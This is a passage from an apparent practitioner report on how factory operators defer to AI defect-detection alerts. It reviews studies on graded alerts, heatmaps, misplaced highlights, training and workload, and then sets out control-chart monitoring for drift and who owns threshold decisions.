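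*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) combines a model that tends to agree with people, to build trust, with one that specialises in correcting their errors. Together, the two raised team accuracy by up to 9% compared with a standard model, although each alone was less accurate than the standard model. In a factory, agreeing with operators to gain their trust could also make them defer when they shouldn't, so a plant would have to test for that separately.

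### Graded alerts

A graded alert, or likelihood alarm, shows how likely it is to be true, for example with red for a probable defect and yellow for a possible one. This lets operators focus where their attention is most useful, although the AI detects no more defects than before. Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found that people using such alarms responded less often overall but more often to true alarms, especially under a high workload.

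Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three alarm designs in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, using 44 students and the simulated chemical plant described earlier. For every 100 containers, 30 were faulty and each design raised 68 alerts, of which 43% were true. The students could not check whether an alert was true.

| Design | Alerts answered |
|---|---|
| One level | 38 of 68 |
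| Two levels | Red (88% true): 16 of 16; yellow (29% true): 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red (88% true): 16 of 16; amber (50% true): 12 of 18; yellow (18% true): 1 of 34 |

Students with graded alerts reworked fewer sound containers, but they did not miss significantly fewer faulty ones. The study may have been too small to find a difference. If students chose at random within each colour, these counts imply that they ignored about 13 true alerts with one alert level and about nine with three levels.

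Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that students using a three-level display had simplified it to two levels by treating yellow as no alert. That would make the display equivalent to a single alert with a stricter threshold. *Do we really need more stages?* reports a follow-up with 60 students that included a strict single alert, which was correct 69% of the time it went off. Students with this alert missed fewer faulty containers than those with any other design, including the graded ones, even though the alert system itself missed more.

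This is the most direct experimental support for the invented example, but every student with the strict alert made exactly the same number of errors, which means that they all followed it completely. They added nothing to the alert system's judgement and only stopped making it worse. In inspection, operators can usually examine the part, so ignoring alerts isn't their only way to deal with false ones.

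In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), participants could examine the evidence themselves. Eighteen students searched X-ray images of bags, 30% of which contained a forbidden item. With an aid that was right 90% of the time, students did worse when its advice had four levels than when it said only "Danger" or "Safe". Their average sensitivity (d′) with the four-level advice was 1.87, below the aid's own 2.56. With aids that were right 70% or 80% of the time, the two formats did not differ significantly. Only six students worked at each accuracy level, so the poor result at 90% could easily be specific to those six.

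Graded alerts therefore seem more likely to save effort than to find more defects. In the 10,000-part example, a plant could show the 141 alerts above the strict threshold in red and the other 404 in yellow. About 29% of the red alerts would be true, but only 1.5% of the yellow ones. Operators who learned to ignore yellow alerts would save 404 checks and miss about six defects, just as if the plant had chosen the strict threshold. The yellow level is useful only if operators check those alerts when they have time, or if someone else does. Two or three levels are probably enough, since the fact-checking experiment found only a small difference between exact and three-level probabilities.

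### Trying a new threshold on part of the line

If the plant has stored the AI's scores, an engineer can calculate how many alerts a new threshold would produce without changing anything on the line. The engineer can use planted defects to find the AI's detection rate at that threshold. Operators' responses are harder to predict, so the plant first has to estimate a response curve, which is the share of true alerts that operators confirm at different levels of alert validity.

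Planted defects can also provide this estimate. If operators confirm 70 of 100 planted defects that the AI has flagged, the 95% confidence interval for their confirmation rate is about 60% to 78%, which just excludes the example's break-even rate of 79%. This interval is calculated as if all operators were equally likely to confirm a defect, and differences between them make it wider.

The curve also has to cover more than one level of validity. Past shifts with different defect rates are an easy place to start, but a bad batch may contain unusually obvious defects, which operators would confirm more often whatever the share of false alerts. A curve measured on quiet days may also not hold on busy ones, since the cry-wolf effect returned among Manzey's students when they had a second task. A plant should draw the curve as a wide band and check whether the preferred threshold differs between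 its upper and lower edges. In the invented example, the plant catches almost the same number of defects at false-alert rates of 1% and 2%, so a rough curve would be good enough to choose between them.

The plant should next try the new threshold on some stations or shifts while the others keep the old one. Assigning shifts at random helps prevent the new setting from getting all the easy products or the most experienced operators. Ideally, each operator works at both settings, in random order, for long enough to get used to each. The plant should exclude the first days after each switch from the main comparison, because operators may still be responding to the previous mix of alerts.

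The trial has to measure joint detection, because the confirmation rate for true alerts can be misleading. Suppose operators confirm only 20% of the six faint defects that only the loose threshold flags, and 77% of the other 42. Their confirmation rate rises from 70% at the loose threshold to 77% at the strict one, although their behaviour hasn't changed and the number of defects caught falls from 33 to 32. The plant should therefore insert its planted defects before the AI inspects the parts, include faint ones, and count every one that escapes. It should also record rejected sound parts and checking time.

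A trial like this needs many defects. In the example, joint detection is about 67% at the loose threshold and 75% at the strict one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the plant would need roughly 450 planted defects at each setting. At five a day, that takes 90 days per setting, so a small plant may have to combine data from several stations or accept a less certain result. Planting more each day would shorten the trial, but it would also raise alert validity, whose effect the plant is trying to measure.

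Before the trial, the plant should write down the result it expects and the result that would make it return to the old threshold, such as a drop of more than three points in joint detection. The people who approve the change can then judge it by a rule set before anyone saw the data. A result far from the prediction suggests that the response curve is wrong, even if the new threshold does better than the old one.

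If the prediction holds, the plant can reuse the curve when it improves the model. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if they combined their curve with the scores of a much stronger AI fact-checker. People would still have decided some cases, though a smaller share, but the gain over full automation was negligible. An operator's curve may shift if a new model makes different kinds of error, so a plant would still want a short trial.

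A plant that installs a new model also has to decide when to let it influence decisions. Bordone, in *An Integrated Model for the Performance Evaluation of Manufacturing Systems*, simulated an inspection line for hydrogen injectors that began with fixed limits and later switched to a learning system. Under the main cost assumptions, switching later reduced the total harm from errors without lowering long-run output, but the best time to switch depended on the relative costs of false alerts and misses.

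Going back to the old threshold restores the old alerts immediately, but operators may not return to their old behaviour. After a month with better alerts, they may trust the looser ones too much at first, or dismiss them sooner than before. The site should therefore keep planting defects for several weeks after a reversal.

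## How displays, order of work and training change deference

A plant can change how much operators defer to the AI without changing the threshold. It can adjust how the AI presents its output, when operators see it, what they learn in training and how much work they have. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory studies of students and other volunteers. The main exception is an experiment at a Siemens factory on heatmaps, which are coloured overlays marking the parts of an image that the model rates as abnormal.

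### Heatmaps at a Siemens factory

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had workers at a factory in Zug, Switzerland, approve or reject circuit boards from photographs. The workers had 35 minutes for 200 images and could compare each board with a picture of a sound one. A model gave every board a quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly sound). The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes, but not how accurate it was. Some workers, chosen at random, saw only the score, and the others also saw a heatmap.

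The results cover 9,600 judgements by 48 people, who had an average of 13.8 years' experience and all knew the products. They included production workers, quality engineers and team leaders.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
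| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Typical time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | – |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of defective boards rejected and the share of sound boards approved. On average, workers who saw only the score would have done better by copying the AI. Of those who also saw the heatmap, 73% did better than the AI.

The heatmap group overruled more of the AI's errors, but this result depends on very few images. The AI's rates imply that it made five errors in 200 images, two misses and three false alerts. The difference between 86.4% and 96.9% is therefore about half an image per worker. The heatmap made a much larger difference on the 195 correct outputs. Workers with only the score wrongly overruled about 13 of these, compared with about three for those with the heatmap. The heatmap mainly helped people who deferred too little. They dismissed between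 four and five of the AI's 26 true alerts on average without it, and about two with it.

Defects were also unusually common in the experiment. Seven of the 50 images of each product (14%) showed one, whereas about 1% of boards at Siemens' Rastatt factory had a confirmed defect. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that workers would normally see fewer defects, but argue that this had little effect on the findings because both groups saw the same images. That makes the comparison fair, but a heatmap might still help less on a real line. In the experiment, 26 of the AI's 29 alerts were true, an alert validity of 90%. If 1% of boards were defective, the same AI's alert validity would be about 35%. Most heatmaps on flagged boards would then highlight something harmless, and workers might learn to ignore them.

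The researchers repeated the task with non-experts from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The heatmap raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 in the factory. Since people who didn't know the boards gained almost as much, the heatmap probably helped mainly by showing people where to look, rather than by letting experts judge the AI's reasoning.

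### Why radiologists overruled fewer errors

The same paper describes a similar experiment with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays online. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, above the AI's 82.2%. But with heatmaps, the radiologists overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong outputs, compared with 57.7% without them.

They still did better overall because they followed 82.1% of correct outputs instead of 72.4%. The fall from 57.7% to 50.8% may be due to chance, since the AI again made only five errors and the difference is about a third of an image per radiologist. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, while the AI alone found 71.4%. Each radiologist missed fewer than one of the seven lesions on average, so most of the wrong outputs they accepted must have been false alerts.

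If the difference between the factory workers and the radiologists is real, the ease of checking a highlight could explain it. A worker can compare a highlighted component with the reference picture and see within seconds whether it is missing. A radiologist may study a highlighted shadow and still not know what it is, and the highlight may make it look more suspicious. Radiologists also have a reason to accept doubtful alerts, because missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. In this respect, ultrasonic inspection is more like reading X-rays than checking circuit boards, so heatmaps might not help its analysts catch false alerts.

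### When the highlight is in the wrong place

An AI can correctly flag an item as defective but highlight a sound part of it. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments on this problem, each with 30 people from a university participant pool. Participants had five seconds to decide whether any of the 81 chocolate bars in a photographed mould was faulty. Before each photograph, they read whether a simulated AI had judged the mould faulty. In half of each experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault.

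The second experiment used small fractures, which were hard to see.

| What the AI did | Share of images | Human errors without boxes | Human errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged a faulty mould, with the fault as the marked location | 47% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Flagged a faulty mould, with a sound bar as the marked location | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed a fault | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Raised a false alert | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
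| Correctly raised no alert | 23% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Across all images, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% and the average time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. But when the box was in the wrong place, participants missed more than half of the faults. The first experiment, with easier faults, showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, and misplaced boxes raised the error rate from 17.2% to 27.4%.

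Eye tracking showed how this happened. When a box was misplaced, participants in the second experiment looked at the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds without boxes. They looked at the actual fault in 54% of cases, compared with 75%. Many seem to have checked the marked bar, found it sound and concluded that the AI was wrong about the whole mould. The misplaced box made them overrule a correct verdict, so their mistake was deferring too little.

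These results are compatible with those from the Siemens factory, because highlights reduced errors overall in both places. Senoner and colleagues did not deliberately misplace any heatmaps, so their experiment could not measure the harm caused by misplaced highlights. Their AI was also wrong on only 2.5% of images, while the chocolate AI gave a wrong verdict or a misplaced highlight on 30%.

In the second chocolate experiment, a correct box prevented errors on 31% of the faulty moulds it marked, and a misplaced one caused errors on 25%. At those rates, boxes help people find more of the flagged faults if fewer than about 55% of the boxes are misplaced. The detector that Deng tested is below that limit, since 39% of its highlighted regions missed the defect. But only 18% of the boxes on faulty moulds were misplaced in the experiment, and people might respond differently to boxes that were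 wrong more often.

Müller and colleagues suggest two reasons why participants stopped searching. Participants may not have known that an AI can be right about a mould while its highlight is wrong, in which case a short explanation might help. Or they may have known this but decided that searching 81 bars was too much work. A plant whose operators skip the search for the second reason would need more accurate highlights, or might do better to hide the ones it can't trust. A plant could find out which reason applies by explaining misplaced highlights to operators and measuring whether they then find more planted defects outside the highlighted area.

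Before using heatmaps, a plant should also check whether they show what drives the model's predictions. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) finds that most industrial papers present heatmaps that seem to mark the right region, without testing whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction. An engineer can test this by covering those pixels and seeing whether the model's score changes. A heatmap could pass that test and still mislead operators if the model reacted to a harmless reflection, so the engineer also has to compare heatmaps with the positions of known defects.

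### Trust without explanations

People in a plant may accept an AI without having it explained to them. Joyce and Nabrzyski (2026), in *Trust Without Understanding*, studied a computer vision system in protein-processing plants that had previously used little digital equipment. They held nine interviews with the supplier's staff and the processor's project lead. The organisation came to accept the system as a measuring device rather than as "AI". It trusted the system because the hardware withstood harsh conditions, errors had minor consequences, and the system passed the plant's usual quality tests, including gauge R&R, which shows how much a measurement varies when people repeat it.

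According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the study, the interviewees considered explanations irrelevant to adoption and sometimes confusing. New supervisors accepted the system's output as "the gospel".

The study shows that engineers and managers can judge a tool by its results, but the researchers interviewed no line inspectors and did not measure how often anyone caught an error. A system can pass gauge R&R while repeating the same wrong measurement, and a supervisor who trusts its output completely is unlikely to notice. The company also adjusted what counted as accurate to keep the system usable, so the system's acceptance is weak evidence that it was right.

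Explanations also take time to read. Oppermann and colleagues, who spent two years working with manufacturers and technology suppliers, warn of "explanation fatigue" and recommend adapting explanations to each user's experience. They have not tested this design principle in an experiment.

### Judging before seeing the AI's output

If operators judge an item before they see the AI's marks, the marks can't distract them from the rest of the image during their first search. The psychologist Melina Kunar tested this in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Twenty people from a university participant pool (average age 19) searched breast X-rays after a short training. They saw 1,000 images under each of two arrangements, and 10% contained a cancer.

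Red boxes correctly marked 60 of the 100 cancers, appeared in the wrong place for 20 and were absent for the other 20. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box, so only about one box in five surrounded a cancer. Alert validity on many inspection lines is much closer to this figure than to the 90% in the Siemens experiment.

Participants missed 29% of the cancers when the boxes appeared together with the image, and 21% when they judged the image first, then saw any boxes and judged again. The number of false alarms did not clearly change.

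The improvement came from cancers with a box in the wrong place. When the box was correct, participants who judged first missed more cancers (11% instead of 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their answer. The order made no clear difference for cancers without a box. Judging first may protect against misplaced marks without helping operators find what the AI misses. If the AI marks nearly every defect correctly, judging first could lower the detection rate.

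Operators may also search less carefully if they know the AI's marks will follow. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people who would later see the marks looked at less of the image beforehand than people who worked without them. In her own experiment, the first judgement took 1.3 seconds and the second only about half a second, so participants probably did not search the image again.

The main drawback of having operators judge items before they see the AI's result is that they have to inspect every item unaided, which removes most of the time the AI could save. In flagged-only review, operators already know that the AI flagged every item, so the plant would have to mix in unflagged items to get an independent judgement. In return, the plant gets the data it needs to tell deference from errors the operators would have made anyway.

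### Showing alerts only on request

Operators could instead decide for themselves when to see the AI's marks. In Kunar's other experiment, participants judged each image and could then ask to see the AI's boxes. They asked for only 34% of the images, and about as often for healthy images as for those with a cancer, so they evidently couldn't tell when they needed help.

When participants had to request the boxes, they missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically. However, they raised fewer false alarms, 17% instead of 30%. A plant that made alerts optional might therefore reject fewer sound parts but let more defects through. The figures are uncertain, partly because Kunar discarded 14% of the responses as implausibly fast or slow. Other researchers have found benefits from marks on request, but participants in one of those studies earned points for good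 results, which may have encouraged them to request marks more often.

A plant could also show every alert and make only the supporting evidence optional. *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* (Aharari, 2026) proposes such a display, based on work with two food-production systems. One checks the size and weight of frozen seafood on trays, and the other monitors the oxygen indicators inside food packages for colour changes.

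Aharari's design shows the operator more detail when the model is less confident. Above 90% confidence, the operator sees only the verdict and a few figures. Between 60% and 90%, the display adds faint highlights and the option to see more. It automatically shows measurements, locations and notes on uncertainty when confidence is below 60%, or below 90% if a mistake could be serious.

This design could spare operators from reading evidence they don't need, but Aharari has not yet evaluated it. It is weakest when the AI is confident but wrong. If a model scores a new kind of defect as a sound part with 95% confidence, the operator gets the least evidence when they need more, even if the defect is dangerous. A plant that adopts the design should therefore also show full evidence for a random sample of high-confidence results.

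### Stating how reliable the AI is

Operators can match their checking to the AI's reliability only if they know how reliable it is, and a single accuracy figure can mislead them. In the 10,000-part example, only 9% of alerts at the loose threshold are true, while 99.97% of unflagged parts are sound. An operator who hears that this AI is "95% accurate" may trust its alerts far too much. The plant should state the reliability of alerts and of unflagged parts separately, and give detection rates for each type of defect where it has them.

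General warnings seem to have little effect. Bertović gave some of her trainees such a warning, and it did not measurably change their ratings of the aid.

Zhou told the students in the X-ray bag-screening experiment how accurate their aid was (70%, 80% or 90%). In interviews, students with the 70% aid said they felt they had to check every image it called safe. They would not accept letting the aid hide those images, but students with the 90% aid were willing to.

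Both attitudes fit the figures, but the 90% group's willingness carried a risk. At that setting, the aid classed about 10% of the forbidden items as safe, so the students couldn't have found those items if the aid had hidden the images it classed as safe. It's unclear how much the stated figure influenced the students, because the groups were very small, every student knew the aid's reliability, and they also learned from using the aid.

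Confidence levels for individual outputs may be more useful than an overall figure, because they show which outputs need checking. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six forms of support in an experiment on meal planning for people with diabetes. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and finally with one of the six forms.

Before getting that support, participants often followed bad advice. In 94 of the 203 cases (46%) where they were right at first and then saw a wrong suggestion, they switched to a wrong answer. Participants who then saw confidence levels became more accurate. Those who answered questions from the AI about its suggestion, or entered their own confidence, did not clearly improve, although both steps were meant to make them think harder.

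In their abstract, Chen and colleagues credit text explanations with improving accuracy, but in their results section they credit visual ones. Participants always received the extra support last, after considering the question twice, so some of the improvement may come from the additional time. Confidence levels can help only if they are calibrated.

### Training with deliberate AI failures

Trainers can put wrong AI outputs into practice sessions and reveal them after the operator has decided, so that operators experience failures they would seldom notice on the line. *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues, 2025) repeats an earlier study's advice that inspectors should learn the limits of automated tools and why those tools fail.

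The evidence that deliberate failures work is indirect. Bertović's trainees accepted fewer wrong outputs if they had caught one early, but they had all received the same training. In the data Liu reanalysed, the tutorial did not help people resist misleading advice.

Training should concentrate on the AI's misses, misplaced highlights and wrong measurements, because operators already get plenty of practice with false alerts at work. It should also include many correct outputs, because an operator who practises mainly on errors may learn to overrule the AI whenever in doubt. That habit would have made the Siemens workers perform worse.

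Trainers should measure how many wrong outputs operators accept and how many correct ones they reject, before and after training. They should repeat the test some weeks later, because a long run of correct outputs on the line may undo the effect of the training. Some sessions could also leave out the AI. Tunukovic and colleagues cite research in which people who had relied on automation did worse at the task by hand than people who had worked without it.

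### Independent double reading

A second operator can catch defects that the first one overlooks. According to Kunar, earlier laboratory experiments found that two people who searched the same breast X-ray missed fewer cancers than one. Pairs who worked together became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, whereas those who worked separately mainly became more willing to report a cancer. Some of the improvement from working separately may therefore come with more false alarms.

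The benefit of a second reading depends on how often both operators make the same mistake. Suppose each operator confirms 80% of the true alerts in the 10,000-part example, and the plant rejects a part if either calls it defective. Together they confirm 96% if their errors are independent, and about 90% if their errors have a correlation of 0.4. At the loose threshold, the second reading catches between five and eight more defects. It takes another 73 minutes at eight seconds per alert. If each operator wrongly confirms 2% of false alerts, it could also double the number of sound parts rejected, from about 10 to 20. A third person could settle disagreements so that fewer sound parts are rejected.

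Showing both operators the same AI output can undo much of the benefit of a second reading. A misplaced highlight could lead both to stop searching too soon, making their errors more alike. The second operator should work without seeing the AI's marks or the first operator's verdict. The plant can also avoid telling operators which items will get a second reading, so that neither relies on the other to check.

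To cut costs, some hospitals have considered replacing the second human reader with software. That works only if the first reader uses the software. When the boxes appeared only on request, Kunar's participants worked without a second opinion on about two-thirds of the images.

### Workload and shift length

Operators with too much to do may accept the AI's output because they have no time to check it. Müller and colleagues cite research in which people checked automated advice less often when they were under time pressure, had several tasks or found the check difficult. In their second experiment, where faults were harder to see, participants more often gave a verdict without looking at the relevant part of the mould. Manzey's students likewise went back to ignoring alerts when they had a third task.

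A plant can respond by removing other duties from the inspection station, adding staff when alerts increase or slowing the line. Each of these raises costs or reduces output. The Siemens workers had about ten seconds per image on average and typically used five, so they had time to look twice at a doubtful board. A plant that introduces heatmaps and then halves the time per board could lose some of the benefit it saw in a trial.

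There is much less evidence about shift length. The Siemens session lasted up to 35 minutes, the chocolate experiments about an hour and Kunar's sessions about two hours, so none of them covers the later hours of a full shift. The sleep-deprived naval operators did not clearly change how they used their aid, but they already knew the task well.

A plant can check whether detection falls during a shift by spreading planted defects evenly over the shift and comparing detection rates by hour. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 80% to 70%, it would need about 290 planted defects in each of the two periods it compares. It should also record alerts per hour. If detection falls late in every shift, operators may need shorter turns at the station. If it falls whenever alerts pile up, shorter turns won't help unless the plant also reduces the queue.

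## Watching for drift and deciding who acts

A threshold or display that works well in a trial can fail months later because products, lighting and operators' habits change. A plant therefore needs people who regularly review alerts and operators' responses and have the authority to act on what they find.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors the 17 image-analysis algorithms that its radiology department built. Software checks for technical failures every day and emails the IT staff. Every week, the team reviews how often each algorithm ran, how often it failed and whether the incoming images have changed. Once a year, the team asks users for feedback and reviews each algorithm as a whole.

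The weekly review has caught faults that an accuracy test would have missed. For example, one algorithm's runs fell to zero because the label on a type of scan had changed and the images no longer reached the algorithm. A factory that tracked only false alerts might mistake such a failure for an improvement, since an AI that receives no images raises no false alerts. In another week, there was a jump in the number of results that users accepted or rejected. One new user had been clicking on the wrong algorithm's results, so the team improved its training material.

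### A routine for each shift, week and quarter

The routine below combines the methods described so far with hospital practice. It does not describe the observed practice of any one factory.

| Review | Measures | Split by | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shift, by the shift lead | Number of alerts, response rate, longest wait, result of a kit of known bad parts | Line | The AI fails to flag a part in the kit, or alerts arrive faster than operators can check them |
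| Each week, by a quality engineer | Confirmation rate, response time, blind re-inspection of 50 dismissed and 50 confirmed alerts | Line and product | A result outside the limits of a control chart, or more wrong verdicts than the plant allows |
| Each quarter, by production, quality and engineering | Planted defects found by the AI and by operators, agreement with right and wrong outputs, re-inspected unflagged items, escapes and returns | Defect type and shift | Detection below the plant's minimum for any type of defect, or an escape that nobody can explain |

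Some triggers need no statistics. If the AI flags every part in the kit at the start of a shift but misses at least one at the end, the plant should hold and reinspect all the parts the AI passed in between.

The other triggers are control limits, which show whether a measure has changed, and action limits, which show whether it is acceptable. If operators confirm only 60% of true alerts every week for a year, their confirmation rate will never cross a control limit, yet they will let through 40% of the defects the AI flags. The plant therefore has to base its action limits on the cost of errors, not on past results.

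The reviews also depend on records that link each AI output to the operator's later decision. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on how companies use AI, notes that production systems frequently don't record this link. Plants must also keep the data long enough to review it. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitoring system on chest X-rays at two British hospital trusts. The system kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted one site's data too late to repeat part of the analysis. A plant that kept data for 30 days but reviewed it quarterly would have the same problem.

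### Control charts

A control chart plots a measure over time, with two limits that mark its normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* explains that the limits help separate common-cause variation, the ordinary ups and downs of a process, from special-cause variation, which has a particular cause that people can find and correct.

For a proportion such as the confirmation rate, University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the usual limits:

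limits = p ± 3 √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the usual rate and n is the number of alerts in the period. If operators usually confirm 30% of 200 alerts a week, the limits are 30% ± 9.7 points, or about 20% and 40%. A week with 41 to 79 confirmed alerts is normal, while a week with 36 (18%) warrants an investigation. If nothing has changed, a weekly result falls outside the limits about once in seven years.

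A plant should take its baseline rate from a fixed period when the inspection worked well. *Impact of clinical decision support on controlled substance prescribing* describes a monthly chart of how often alerts influenced doctors' decisions to prescribe opioids, with 2016 as the baseline. If a plant recalculated the baseline every month, a slow decline would lower the chart's limits too.

The formula assumes that the underlying rate stays the same between periods. On the Siemens circuit-board line, operators confirmed about 1.05% of roughly 3,300 alerts a day, which gives limits of about 0.5% and 1.6%. But the rate varied widely between the line's inspection configurations, so a day spent mostly on one of them could fall outside the limits even if nothing had gone wrong. The plant could keep a separate chart for each configuration. SPC for Excel, a software supplier, describes another option,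 the Laney p′ chart, which is a version for large samples with limits that allow for the extra variation between periods.

However, every split leaves less data for each chart. If three shifts share the 200 alerts equally, the limits for each shift widen to about 13% and 47%, so a fall to 18% in one shift would go unnoticed that week. More charts also produce more false signals. A plant with 60 weekly charts, one for each combination of five lines, four defect types and three shifts, should expect a false signal about every six weeks. The engineer who investigates them may start to dismiss signals, as operators dismiss alerts when many are false. It is better to chart each line weekly and compare shifts and defect types over a quarter.

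### What a fall or a rise can mean

A change in the confirmation rate isn't enough to identify its cause. Suppose 64 of the 200 weekly alerts are true, and operators confirm 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones. Each of the three changes below lowers the confirmation rate from 30% to 18%.

| What changed | Alerts per week | Real defects dismissed per week | Real defects expected among 50 dismissed alerts |
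|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 6 | 2 |
| More false alerts | 352 | 6 | 1 |
| Fewer defects | 166 | 3 | 1 |
| Operators dismiss more true alerts | 200 | 31 | 9 |

The number of alerts gives a first clue. Re-inspecting 50 dismissed alerts takes less than an hour at one minute each, and it clearly separates the last case from the others. Re-inspection doesn't reveal a fourth possible cause, that the AI is missing more defects. This also reduces the number of true alerts, so it looks the same as a drop in defects in the routine record. Distinguishing the two requires planting defects or checking unflagged items.

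| Likely cause | Re-inspection | Planted items | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fall:** more false alerts | Few real defects among dismissed alerts | AI and operators find the usual share | Check lighting, cameras and new product variants; correct the fault or retrain the model; add staff until then |
| **Fall:** fewer defects | Few real defects among dismissed or unflagged items | AI and operators find the usual share | Set a new baseline; reconsider the threshold |
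| **Fall:** the AI misses more defects | More defects among unflagged items | AI flags fewer | Hold the affected parts; return to full human inspection or an earlier model |
| **Fall:** operators dismiss true alerts | Many real defects among dismissed alerts | AI flags the usual share, operators confirm fewer | Re-inspect recent dismissals; reduce false alerts or workload; give feedback |
| **Rise:** a better model | Confirmed alerts are real; no more defects than usual among unflagged items | AI finds at least the usual share | Set a new baseline |
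| **Rise:** more defects | Confirmed alerts are real | AI and operators find the usual share | Find the cause earlier in production; add staff |
| **Rise:** operators accept whatever the AI flags | Many sound items among confirmed alerts | Operators also confirm alerts planted on sound items | Allow more time; practise with wrong alerts; ask for a judgement before the AI's on a sample |

The last row requires planted false alerts as well as planted defects, since an operator who confirms every alert would otherwise get a perfect score.

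A high dismissal rate can also come from the way an alert works. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that reminded nurses to arrange a suicide assessment after they had already completed one. Nurses were right to dismiss it, and more training wouldn't have helped. Before a plant tries to change operators' behaviour, it should therefore ask them why they dismiss an alert.

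Agreement between people and AI is just as hard to interpret. In the X-ray test by Luis and colleagues, four readers at each site accepted or rejected the AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one site but rose at the other, which the researchers took as a sign of growing automation bias. The rise could also mean that the readers had learned when the AI was reliable. The agreement figures didn't include the correct diagnoses, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

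The confirmation rate can also stay steady when something has changed. Suppose the share of true alerts falls from 32% to 20%, while operators become more willing to accept alerts and now confirm 95% of the true ones and 14% of the false ones. The confirmation rate stays at 30%, but the operators reject 22 sound parts a week instead of three. The weekly re-inspection should therefore continue even when the chart looks normal.

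### Charts that accumulate small changes

An ordinary control chart is slow to reveal a small change. If the confirmation rate falls from 30% to 25%, the rate for a week with 200 alerts has only about a 6% chance of being below the lower limit, so the plant would wait 17 weeks on average for a signal.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations from week to week. According to SAS's *XCHART Statement*, it detects shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations more efficiently than an ordinary chart. The fall from 30% to 25% is within that range, at about 1.5 standard deviations.

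In this example, the engineer subtracts the number of confirmed alerts each week from 55, which is halfway between the usual 60 and the 50 that a rate of 25% would produce. The engineer adds the result to a running total, resets the total to zero if it becomes negative, and investigates if the total exceeds 20. Suppose operators confirm 52, 49, 51 and 47 alerts over four weeks. All four results are within the ordinary limits, but the running total goes from 3 to 9, 13 and then 21, which is high enough to signal a change. After a fall to 25%, this chart gives a signal in about five weeks on average. If the rate hasn't changed, it gives a false signal less than once in ten years.

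The engineer would need a second running total to detect a rise, which matters for deference because people may gradually start to accept more alerts. Luis and colleagues applied similar charts to the AI's findings, designing them to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the AI would report a given abnormality. They adjusted the charts for patients' age and sex, and a factory could adjust for the product instead.

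Some plants add rules to the ordinary chart, such as treating eight weeks in a row below the usual rate as a signal. NCSS's *P Charts* cautions that several such rules together produce false signals much more often.

### Who owns which decision

A signal is useful only if someone has to respond to it. The following division of responsibilities is also a synthesis.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
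| The highest acceptable escape rate for each type of defect | The quality manager |
| The number of false alerts the line can afford to check | The production manager |
| A change of threshold within those limits | One named person in production, once quality staff have approved the test results |
| Stopping the line or holding parts | Any operator or shift lead |
| Switching off the AI | The shift lead |
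| Switching it back on | The quality manager |
| Review after a change or an escape | Someone who did not approve the threshold |

*The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* (Panigrahi, 2026) argues that operations leaders should be responsible for the thresholds. A software supplier wants settings that suit many customers, and an IT department wants a secure system that keeps running. Neither knows what a false alert or a miss costs on a particular line. Panigrahi is an executive at a company that sells software to manufacturers, but the argument goes against the interest of suppliers who want to keep control of the settings.

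Panigrahi's argument is a good one against leaving the threshold to IT or the supplier, but it is weaker against quality staff, whom Panigrahi doesn't discuss and who may know the line just as well. Production managers also answer for output, which gives them a reason to prefer the strict threshold. In the 10,000-part example, moving from the loose to the strict threshold saves almost 400 checks, or about five hours at 45 seconds each. The saving appears the same day, but it may be months before customers find the six extra defects that the AI misses. Quality managers have the opposite incentive, since they answer for defects that reach customers but not for the hours that operators spend on false alerts.

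Other proposals give some control to people outside production. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an air traffic control example in which the people who check compliance are separate from those who run the operation. Deloitte recommends independent validation, a service it also sells, for AI that inspects food. An independent reviewer has less reason to favour output, but knows less about the line and can't respond when a lamp fails during the night shift.

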